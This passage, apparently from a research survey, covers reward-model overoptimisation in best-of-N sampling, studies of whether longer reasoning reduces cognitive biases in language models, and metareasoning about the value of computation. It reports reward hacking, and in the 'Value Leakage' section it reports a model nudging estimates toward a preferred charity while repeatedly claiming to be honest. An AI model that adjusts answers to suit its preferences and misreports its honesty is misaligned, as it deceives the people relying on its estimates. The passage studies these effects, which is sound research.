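Best-of-N sampling from language models is a direct example of picking from noisy estimates. A model writes N answers to the same question, and a program returns the one with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A larger N gives the program more good answers to choose from, but also more answers that the reward model overrates.

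Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the result at OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller scorers on its preferences, selected answers with the small scorers, and checked the selected answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, following

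$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where n is the number of candidates and d measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 raises it only from 2.4 to 3.2. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger scorers had a smaller β, so quality fell less.

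The simplest form of the optimizer's curse cannot explain the fall. If true quality and the scorer's errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the shrinkage formula applies, so a higher score always means a higher expected quality, though the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues suspected that the scorer had learned rules that fail on unusual answers. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data but not beyond a certain length.

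Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which kinds of error cause a fall. Rank all possible answers to a question by score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at each rank. The expected quality of the selected answer is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

At N = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, so the scorer's accuracy on the other 99% matters much less. V can fall only if Q decreases somewhere. Q never decreases when errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve. When very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, an extreme score may carry almost no information about quality, and with enough candidates the chosen option is then no better than a random pick.

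Normally distributed errors can do even more damage if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring answer is then right 59% of the time when picked from three answers, 47% when picked from ten and only 11% when picked from a hundred. The very highest scores nearly all belong to wrong answers, because their scores vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also derives a fall in accuracy from normally distributed scores when the scores of wrong answers vary enough. It proposes a stopping rule that needs only the scores, although the rule assumes that right and wrong answers form fairly distinct groups.

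### Limiting the damage

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, recorded a clear rise and fall on school mathematics problems, using a small Llama model and up to 512 candidates. To lower the scores of unusual answers, they trained a second network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score. Like the Bayesian correction, this changes the choice by reducing less reliable estimates more.

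The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Test | Scorer alone | Scorer minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

In one GSM8K problem, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. The scorer's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was long and neatly organised, but it used half of David's amount instead. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without using the scorer worked best, so the penalty could not make a bad scorer useful.

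A simpler remedy is to stop increasing N when quality peaks. On GSM8K, the right limit on N would have recovered 7.8 of the 9.6 points that the penalty gained at N = 512. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes conditions under which quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, which makes the best setting easier to find.

Gui and colleagues tested limits on the number of candidates across 65 combinations of a task and a scorer, with 32 candidates per question. Candidates scoring in the top eighth were worse than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. In one of these, accuracy peaked at two candidates and then fell by 5.9 percentage points. In three others, any selection by score reduced accuracy, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by 32 candidates. They set a limit using half the data and tested it on the other half.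 Compared with always using 32 candidates, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six bad combinations but by only 0.85 on average across all 65. An ordinary measure of how well the scorer ranks answers was about as good as their new measure at predicting where a limit would help.

More training data for the scorer also raises the level at which selection stops helping. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as

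$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}$$

where M is the number of human comparisons used in training and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' d. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. It implies that K should grow in step with ln M, since stronger selection than this adds risk without adding to the achievable gain. The returns on data are small, however. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%.

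A test with few candidates cannot show that selecting from many is safe. If a scorer is wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, Gui and colleagues' bound implies that these errors can change accuracy by at most about three percentage points with 32 candidates. With several thousand candidates, nearly every selected answer comes from that top 0.1%.

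## Whether language models become less biased when they think longer

Best-of-N sampling uses extra computation to generate more answers. A language model can also use it on a single answer by writing out its reasoning first, which developers train "reasoning models" to do. The number of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer, roughly measures how long it has thought.

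If a bias comes from too little computation, more reasoning tokens should reduce it. In the early-stopping model of anchoring, an agent that closes 90% of the gap to the right answer in 22 steps would close 99% of it in 44. Psychologists who distinguish fast, intuitive judgment from slow deliberation similarly expect deliberation to correct intuitive errors. But if a model treats an anchor as a hint, or has learned the bias from its training text, longer reasoning may only elaborate the same mistake.

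### Thirty decisions at several reasoning lengths

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the prediction on 30 short management decisions from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Besides anchoring, these were:

- framing, or choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses
- loss aversion, or giving losses more weight than equal gains
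- escalation of commitment, or sticking with a failing plan because of earlier investment
- availability, or judging by how easily examples come to mind
- confirmation bias, or favouring evidence for what one already believes.

Each decision came in two versions, intended to differ only in an irrelevant detail such as an anchor. The model answered each version ten times, on a scale of 7 or 11 points. The bias score is the difference between the two average answers divided by the length of the scale, so 0.1 is a shift of one point on the 11-point scale. A positive score means the detail shifted the model's answers in the direction it usually shifts people's.

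The experiment covered seven models from four families and used 12,350 model calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 can answer with reasoning on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 always reason, so Kraishan compared them with related models that answer directly. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many the models used.

| Model | Tokens used at a limit of 1,024 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 |
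|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher, a difference chance could easily produce (p = .157). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so any reduction in bias is likely to be very small compared with the average scores of 0.24 to 0.29 without reasoning in the three families other than Claude.

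Bias did not reliably fall as models used more tokens. Claude's bias changed by an estimated +0.003 each time its token use doubled. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly, but the model used almost the same number of tokens at every limit above zero, so its result only compares some reasoning with none.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
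| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. It did so in all seven models, and its average effect was 1.89 times its standard deviation across models, limits and decisions (d = 1.89). Framing was the only bias with a statistically significant reversal after Kraishan corrected for the number of tests.

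The negative scores are hard to interpret. Kraishan points out that an agent maximising expected value would produce the same reversal on the loss-aversion questions. If so, the rational answers to the two versions differ, and a rational response is scored as a bias. Reasoning that moved a model closer to maximising expected value would then make it look more biased. Loss aversion has the largest average score of the six, so this could distort the overall comparison considerably. The anchoring result is easier to interpret, and Kraishan also found no reliable decline there with more tokens.

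Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have slightly reduced anchoring. When Kraishan tested this instruction, anchoring fell on all five questions, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .057). With only five questions, all the scores would move in the same direction about 6% of the time even if the instruction had no effect.

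The models also did little thinking. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens, or fewer than a hundred words, and Claude used between about 440 and 620 tokens. Even the model that used the most tokens averaged no more than about 3,400 on any question, so we can't tell from this experiment what tens of thousands of tokens would do. Raising the limit may not make a model think longer, since Claude stopped well short of the two higher limits.

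### Problems with something to calculate

Reasoning seems to help more when the right answer follows from a calculation. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles such as a 70% chance of $100. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, compared with below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for 360 human participants. The order of the options and whether they were worded as gains or losses hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones.

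This comparison is between kinds of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tokens. By comparing related open models, Ge and colleagues traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. All their gambles were variations on three pairs, which they chose because people tend to depart from expected value on them.

Models that answer directly can be very sensitive to framing. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used scenarios such as an outbreak that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the text described the first programme as letting 400 people die, the share of safe choices fell by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. People also tend to gamble more when outcomes are described as losses,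 so the reversed framing effect in Kraishan's experiment does not always occur in language models.

Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read up to four cards with more information about the options. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the information favoured the safe option, so GPT-4.1's gap may have shrunk only because the cards gave it a new reason to choose that option under either wording.

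Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models followed the conditions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem more closely with reasoning turned on. A small Qwen3 model switched from the safe option to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But prompting the model to feel fear made it refuse nearly every gamble. In the paper's illustration, the model works out that gambling is better, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. Reasoning can make a model better both at calculating and at following an unhelpful cue.

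### Negotiating and judging

In negotiations, reasoning helped some models resist an anchor. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told a seller to open with a price above its target and measured how much worse the buyer did. On their scale, the buyer scores 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price the researchers considered acceptable.

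| Buyer | Loss from the high opening price | Loss if warned about the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost less than its base model with or without a warning. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o only when the researchers warned it, perhaps because without the warning it had no reason to treat the opening price as misleading. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that reasoning partly protected models against anchoring, and that conventional remedies did not eliminate it.

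Longer thinking has had mixed effects on bias when language models judge other models' answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested whether judgments stayed the same when irrelevant features changed, such as the order of two answers. Turning on reasoning raised consistency from 83–91% to 91–94%, excluding a test involving answer length, which the study treated separately. But *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models still tended to prefer answers in later positions. Phrases that imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think", also influenced their judgments.

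Prompting a model to write out its reasoning, which is different from training it to reason, can increase its position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked four small open models to do this before choosing between options. The estimated position bias rose in three of them, for example from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and changed direction in the fourth, Qwen3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14.

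Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy on tasks designed to have this effect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduced such tasks because models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned.

### When the answer affects how long a model thinks

Comparing long and short answers from the same model can be misleading, because a model may keep thinking when its first result conflicts with its preferences. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers set the threshold at the model's own median estimate, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time. Claude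 Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

In one case, a good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million, then 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and stopped at 36 million. As it did so, it repeatedly stated that it was giving an honest estimate.

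In most of the models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. Betley and colleagues warn that this may be a selection effect. Suppose a model can make up to three independent estimates, each equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, and stops as soon as one falls on the good side.

| Estimates made | Share of runs (%) | Runs ending on the good side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
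| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 |
| All runs | 100 | 87.5 |

The shortest runs look completely biased and the longest look unbiased, but the extra thinking creates the bias. If the model always stopped after one estimate, only 50% of its answers would fall on the good side.

Setting how much a model reasons gives better evidence than comparing runs in which the model decided for itself. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, which would not be expected from the three-estimate example. Stopping at a welcome answer is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

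*BiasTrace* (2026) found the opposite correlation in Qwen3 models, where both longer reasoning and overthinking predicted biased outputs. Reasoning that the researchers labelled as overthinking averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. Here too, longer reasoning may not cause the bias, since a prompt that tends to produce a biased answer may also produce longer reasoning.

### Does reading from left to right make bias unavoidable?

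If longer reasoning does not reliably remove a bias, the cause may be how the model processes text. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that anchoring and order effects are unavoidable in ordinary language models, which process text from left to right. At each token, such a model draws on the tokens so far, weighting each one through a mechanism called attention, and a mask prevents it from drawing on later tokens. The first token can therefore affect how the model processes everything after it, while the last can affect only what the model writes next.

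Wu and colleagues' first theorem concerns primacy, an advantage for early information. They add up the attention each position receives from itself and from later positions. If every position spreads its attention evenly, the totals for a four-token text are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25 in each layer of the network. They then claim that earlier positions always receive more in total, but their proof doesn't account for later positions attending to some tokens more than others. Suppose that in a three-token text the second token attends only to itself, while the third gives 90% of its attention to the second and 10% to itself. The totals are then 1, 1.9 and 0.1, so the second position receives the most.

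The theorem states that, for at least some text, reordering must change the model's output. To prove it, Wu and colleagues assume that the output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens. If reordering never changed the output, position would not matter, which contradicts the assumption. The proof therefore assumes its conclusion and does not need the attention totals.

Some dependence on order is also necessary, because a model must distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". This dependence is a bias only when order should not matter, as when a judge compares two candidate answers, and the theorem does not show that order must affect such cases. A program that adds up a list reads one number at a time and gets the same total in any order, and exact Bayesian updating is also unaffected by order.

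The theorem also does not establish that early text has the advantage, since a model that favours the last item is just as sensitive to order. Wu and colleagues predict that the advantage of early text grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found instead that this advantage weakened as inputs took up more of the maximum length a model can process, while the advantage of late text stayed about the same.

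### Attention to an anchor

The second theorem is that if a model attends to an anchor placed before a question, its answer must carry some information about the anchor. Wu and colleagues give a rough lower limit, found by multiplying the average attention to the anchor by the information in its internal representation and adding this up over all layers. For a typical model with 32 layers, they calculate

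$$32 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 3.2 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is a unit of information. Learning which of two equally likely anchors a model was given provides only ln 2, or about 0.69, nats. So in an experiment with one high and one low anchor, the model's answer could not carry 3.2 nats about which one it was given.

Wu and colleagues describe the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the argument would fail even with a better number. Attention brings information about the anchor into the model's internal state, but later steps can discard it. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, the answer can carry at most as much information about the anchor as the internal state does. The theorem requires a lower limit on how much information the answer carries, and the inequality gives only an upper limit. For example, a model can attend to the number 37 before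 a question about the capital of France and still answer "Paris" whatever the number is.

Even if the answer did depend on the anchor, it might move away from the anchor rather than towards it. The proof also doesn't depend on left-to-right processing, because a model that reads in both directions can attend to an anchor too.

Anchors seem to affect a model less when it is more confident in its own answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which confident models resisted anchors even when their answers were wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when their answers were right.

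### The cost of averaging over orders

The third theorem concerns the cost of removing order effects by running the model on every possible order and averaging the results. With n items there are n! orders, or 3,628,800 for ten items. A random sample of k orders is much cheaper and leaves a typical error of at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad C \le \frac{1}{2}$$

where C is the standard deviation of the output probability across orders. To bring the error down to 0.01 in the worst case, one needs (0.5/0.01)², or 2,500 runs. Wu and colleagues write that it takes about 10,000, but their own formula gives the lower figure. An error of 0.05 takes only 100 runs.

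This part of the argument correctly describes one method, but other methods can take much less computation. A judge comparing two answers needs only two runs to cover both orders. If the model can score each item in a separate conversation, ten items need ten runs, and their order has no effect. Averaging over orders does not remove the effect of an anchor that appears in every version of the prompt.

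### Tests on models and people

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, mostly from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3, with 200 anchoring questions each. The anchor appeared in one of eight positions in a short text. The six anchoring rates they tabulate range from 38.4% for Mistral-Large to 51.2% for Llama 3 70B. Anchoring was weaker when the anchor appeared later in the text. An exponential curve explained 89% of the variation, compared with 81% for a power law and 74% for a straight line.

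The good fit shows that position mattered in these models, but it does not test whether the effect is unavoidable. The exponential curve comes from Wu and colleagues' added assumption that attention decays exponentially with distance, not from the theorems.

They then predicted the size of the effect in people, using the formula

$$d = \kappa\,(1 - e^{-\beta L})$$

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The decay rate β = 0.0127 comes from the language models, and L = 4 is an estimate of how many items human working memory can hold. The part in brackets is only 0.05, so the constant κ has to be between about 7 and 11 to give the predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55. Wu and colleagues set κ from earlier anchoring experiments with people, which means the prediction owes much more to those experiments than to the theory of language models.

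In the first human experiment, 289 people saw an anchor either before or after background information. Their estimates were 51% of the way from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came first and 68% when it came last. Wu and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.52, which is within their range. But the effect is about 0.79 when calculated from their reported averages and standard deviations, and about 0.76 when calculated from their test statistic, both well above that range.

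The second experiment had 175 participants, who kept either a two-digit or a six-digit number in mind while answering. The anchor's position mattered more with six digits (d = 0.41). It mattered less for people with better working memory, with d falling from 0.61 in the lowest third to 0.24 in the highest. These results support a link between limited memory and order effects in people, but they don't show that the cause resembles a language model's mask. An early anchor may, for instance, change how people interpret the information that follows.

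Comparing different kinds of language model tests the architectural argument more directly. Diffusion language models do not have to generate text from left to right, and they use a different attention mechanism. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) paired them with ordinary models of similar ability. Average accuracy was practically the same, and each diffusion model was at least as robust as its counterpart. This is consistent with left-to-right processing having some effect, but the models may also differ in their training.

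### Results on newer models

Some newer models largely ignore irrelevant anchors in simple questions. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models for factual quantities after showing them numbers one and a half times too high or too low. The prompt attributed the numbers to an unrelated random-number generator. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed only small average effects, while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 0.95. Pilot tests suggested that GPT-6.1 already knew many of the answers, so its result is weak evidence of how it handles anchors when it is unsure.

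The models also did well on problems like the cab problem, where people often neglect the prior. Their answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule when the question included all the figures.

In one experiment, Jhang tested whether Gemini 3.8 Flash, at low and high reasoning effort, judged "A and B" too likely compared with B alone. Asking about them in separate conversations instead of together raised the model's estimate for "A and B" relative to its estimate for B by 3.37 percentage points at low effort and 3.34 at high effort, so more effort made practically no difference to this inconsistency.

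Asking for five weighted estimates in one reply and averaging them did not reliably reduce anchoring either. It lowered Qwen3 8B's anchoring from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, from 0.04 to 0.20. The model generates the later estimates with the earlier ones in its context, so the five are not independent and may share the same error.

Newer models still show anchoring when they work as agents. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured anchoring in ten models that could search for information. The effect was 9.6 points for Claude Fable 5, 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten models showed almost no effect in a comparison labelled "passive". Among the six models with a reported sunk-cost figure, Claude Opus 5 had the largest effect, at 15 points, compared with 6.7 for the smaller and older Claude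 Haiku 4.5.

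## Deciding how much computation a decision deserves

Longer reasoning does not reliably make language models less biased, and it always takes time and money. An agent therefore has to judge when further thinking will improve a decision enough to justify both. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces its mathematical treatment to 1968, when J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve the decision.

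### The value of computation

Let b stand for an agent's current beliefs and b′ for its beliefs after a computation c. If the agent will act straight afterwards, the value of the computation is

$$VOC(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_a EU(a \mid b')\right] - \max_a EU(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected utility of the act the agent will choose after the computation, averaged over the possible results. The second is the expected utility of the act it would choose now. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) sets out Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's general definition, which also counts the benefit of any computations that follow. The agent runs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

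Suppose option A is worth 10 and the agent estimates option B at 8. A computation will show that B is really worth either 14 or 2, with equal chance. Without the computation, the agent takes A and gets 10. If it runs the computation, it takes B and gets 14 half the time, and takes A and gets 10 the other half, for an average of 12. The computation adds 2 on average, so the agent should run it if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

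All of that gain comes from the case where the agent changes its decision, so the value of the same computation depends on the alternative.

| Known value of A | Result of choosing now | Average result after computing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 (B) | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 (either) | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 (A) | 12 | 2 |
| 13 | 13 (A) | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 15 (A) | 15 | 0 |

Computation is most useful here when the options look equally good. If A is worth 15, the agent still learns just as much about B, but the computation has no value because the agent will choose A whatever the result.

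The speed at which an answer loses value can also determine which method an agent should use. Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* describes a program in an intensive-care unit that must estimate the probability of a condition while the patient waits for treatment. Suppose a thorough method works towards an answer worth 100 and closes a fifth of the remaining gap every minute. A rough method can only reach 60, but it closes three-fifths of its gap every minute. If each minute of delay takes 5% off the value of any answer, the thorough method is better. It yields at most 55, after about seven and a half minutes, while the rough method yields at most 48. If the patient gets worse and each minute takes off 40%, the rough method yields at most 22 and the thorough one 13.

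### The regress and the usual way out

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent could first estimate whether that estimate is worth making, and so on. Horvitz noted this "infinite analytical regress" and concluded that designers would have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on metareasoning.

Even without the regress, exact metareasoning is intractable, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a limited amount can be better than none or the full calculation. Suppose running a computation reduces an agent's reward by 1.5, but improves half of its decisions by 2 and makes no difference to the rest. Always computing loses 0.5 per decision on average, and never computing gains nothing. An agent that computes only when it helps gains 0.25 on average, so checking whether it will help is worthwhile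 if the check reduces the reward by less than 0.25 per decision.

The usual shortcut, which the formula above uses, is to judge each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this assumption in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat an alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function while examining far fewer positions. They also showed that the assumption does not hold in general.

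Judging each computation alone fails when two are useful only together. Suppose option B is now to join two parts, which is worth 14 if they are the same size and 2 if they are not. Each part is equally likely to be large or small, and each measurement subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff. After one measurement the chance of a match is still 50%, so B is still worth 8 and the agent would still choose A. Judged alone, the measurement has a value of −0.5, so the agent measures neither part. Measuring both would raise the expected payoff by 2, minus 1 for the measurements, so the agent misses a net gain of 1.

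Hay and colleagues proved that the one-at-a-time rule can stop computing too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends computing, the best possible policy computes too. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), adds that the rule is optimal if each computation helps less than the one before. A tornado warning may not satisfy this condition, because several simulations of the storm might justify skipping an evacuation when one could not. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) accepts the same risk of stopping too early in an agent that chooses at every step between acting on its plan and pausing to improve it.

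Hay and colleagues partly remedy this by considering any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. This would solve the example with the two parts, since both measurements concern B. In simulated choices among 25 options, their method clearly beat the one-at-a-time rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice. Their method would still miss the value of doing two computations together if they concern different options.

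The value of computation also reveals two flaws in UCT, the tree search from the section on games. Its formula comes from gambling problems in which every trial has a real payoff, so it avoids options that look bad, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The formula also has no rule for when to stop. Hay and colleagues changed how a Go program chose simulations at the current position, let it stop early and carried the unused simulations over to later moves. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the original.

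An optimal policy can sometimes use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth. Suppose an option succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent simulates it until successes outnumber failures by two, or the reverse. Each pair of simulations has a 4/9 chance of leaving successes and failures equal. The agent is then back where it began, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. About 1.7% of the time the agent will be undecided after ten simulations, and there is no upper limit on how many it may run. To an observer, the longest runs would look like a failure to cut losses.

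An agent can also limit the regress by learning in advance a policy for choosing computations, which leaves little metareasoning to do when it makes a decision. Callaway and colleagues report that their learned policy was nearly optimal on three kinds of test problem. It was also useful in an emergency-management scenario after they accounted for the computation that metareasoning required.

### How closely people's planning matches the best policy

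Callaway's group then compared human planning with the optimal policy in four experiments published in 2022. In the first, participants moved a spider three steps across a web in which each stop hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. They could click on a stop to reveal its value, which made each step of their planning visible, but each click imposed a three-second wait. The researchers could solve the problem of what to click next, even though it has over four billion possible states.

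Participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the best policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have. They achieved about five-sixths of the possible improvement over random clicking. In this web, the best policy mostly examines the route that currently looks most promising. People did the same with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% of random clicks.

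In the second experiment, the large gains and losses came at the start of each route, at the end, or anywhere along it, depending on the layout. Each layout favours a different order of search, and people tended towards the order that suited it. In the fourth experiment, people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, and the optimal model, with an added preference for searching forwards, again predicted their searches best.

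People in the experiments also deviated systematically from the best policy. That policy stops mainly when one route is far enough ahead of the next best, but people responded much less to this lead (the standardised regression coefficient was 1.68 for people and 4.64 for the best policy). People also preferred to search forwards from the start. When they could click anywhere and the layout gave no reason to prefer either direction, 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a stop they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% under the best policy. This bias reduced their performance only slightly, because a policy restricted to searching forwards does nearly as well as the best one.

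We can learn more from these results about what people examined than about how much they examined, because the researchers inferred how burdensome participants found each click from the participants' own behaviour. Someone who clicked too little would therefore appear to find clicking burdensome.

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied how long players thought about their moves in more than 12 million games. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in winning chances between the best move found by a 15-ply Stockfish search and the move Stockfish would choose after searching one ply. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when this difference was 0.4 than when it was zero. The relationship was modestly stronger in better players. These results show that people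 think longer when thinking is more useful, but they could still be thinking too long or too briefly on every move.

This measure relies on hindsight, because it uses the result of a search that the player has not yet done when deciding how long to think. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated the benefit a player could have expected beforehand, and this estimate predicted thinking time better. Players thought longer when several moves might have turned out best, even if the deep search only confirmed their first choice. The extra thinking was reasonable at the time, even when it had no value in hindsight.

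### Language models that change strategy as problems grow

In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) looked for a similar sensitivity in language models. Each of their puzzles lists the values of several on-off variables in a series of trials, along with an outcome that depends on just two of the variables through a known logical rule. The model has to find that pair. It can test one pair at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out.

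With three variables, and so only three pairs, models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly tested the pairs one by one. With up to 16 variables and 120 pairs, they used elimination more often. Both reasoning models and ordinary ones made this switch, although nobody had told them to save effort. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource-rational behaviour emerges by itself when models reason at length.

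The experiment shows that the models' strategy depends on the problem, but not that they switched at the right point or that switching saved any effort, because Hu and colleagues never calculated the optimal amount of effort. Testing this would require making a model solve the same puzzles with each strategy and comparing the accuracy and length of its answers. Hu and colleagues' analysis found that the two strategies take a similar amount of work in the worst case. The size of the puzzle and the number of trials explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy (a pseudo-R² of 0.16). Another language model classified the strategies, and its labels matched human labels 86% of the time.

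The models used elimination less when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on", known as XOR, and the Qwen models hardly used it at all. Hu and colleagues argue that this is sensible because each XOR trial eliminates few pairs. But if the variables are independent and each is on half the time, an XOR trial eliminates half of the wrong pairs on average, compared with at most three-eighths for the rule "both are on". A better explanation may be that elimination is harder to keep track of under XOR. With "both are on", a positive outcome rules out every variable that was off, whereas an XOR trial can rule out a variable completely only if its value differs from all the others. Hu and colleagues also allow that longer reasoning may reflect limits on what a model can keep track of rather than a deliberate use of resources.

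### Six problems on one budget

When several problems share a budget, effort spent on one leaves less for the others. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, without labels. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such a set. It limited the number of tokens a model could write or, when the model had tools, the number of computing actions it could take.

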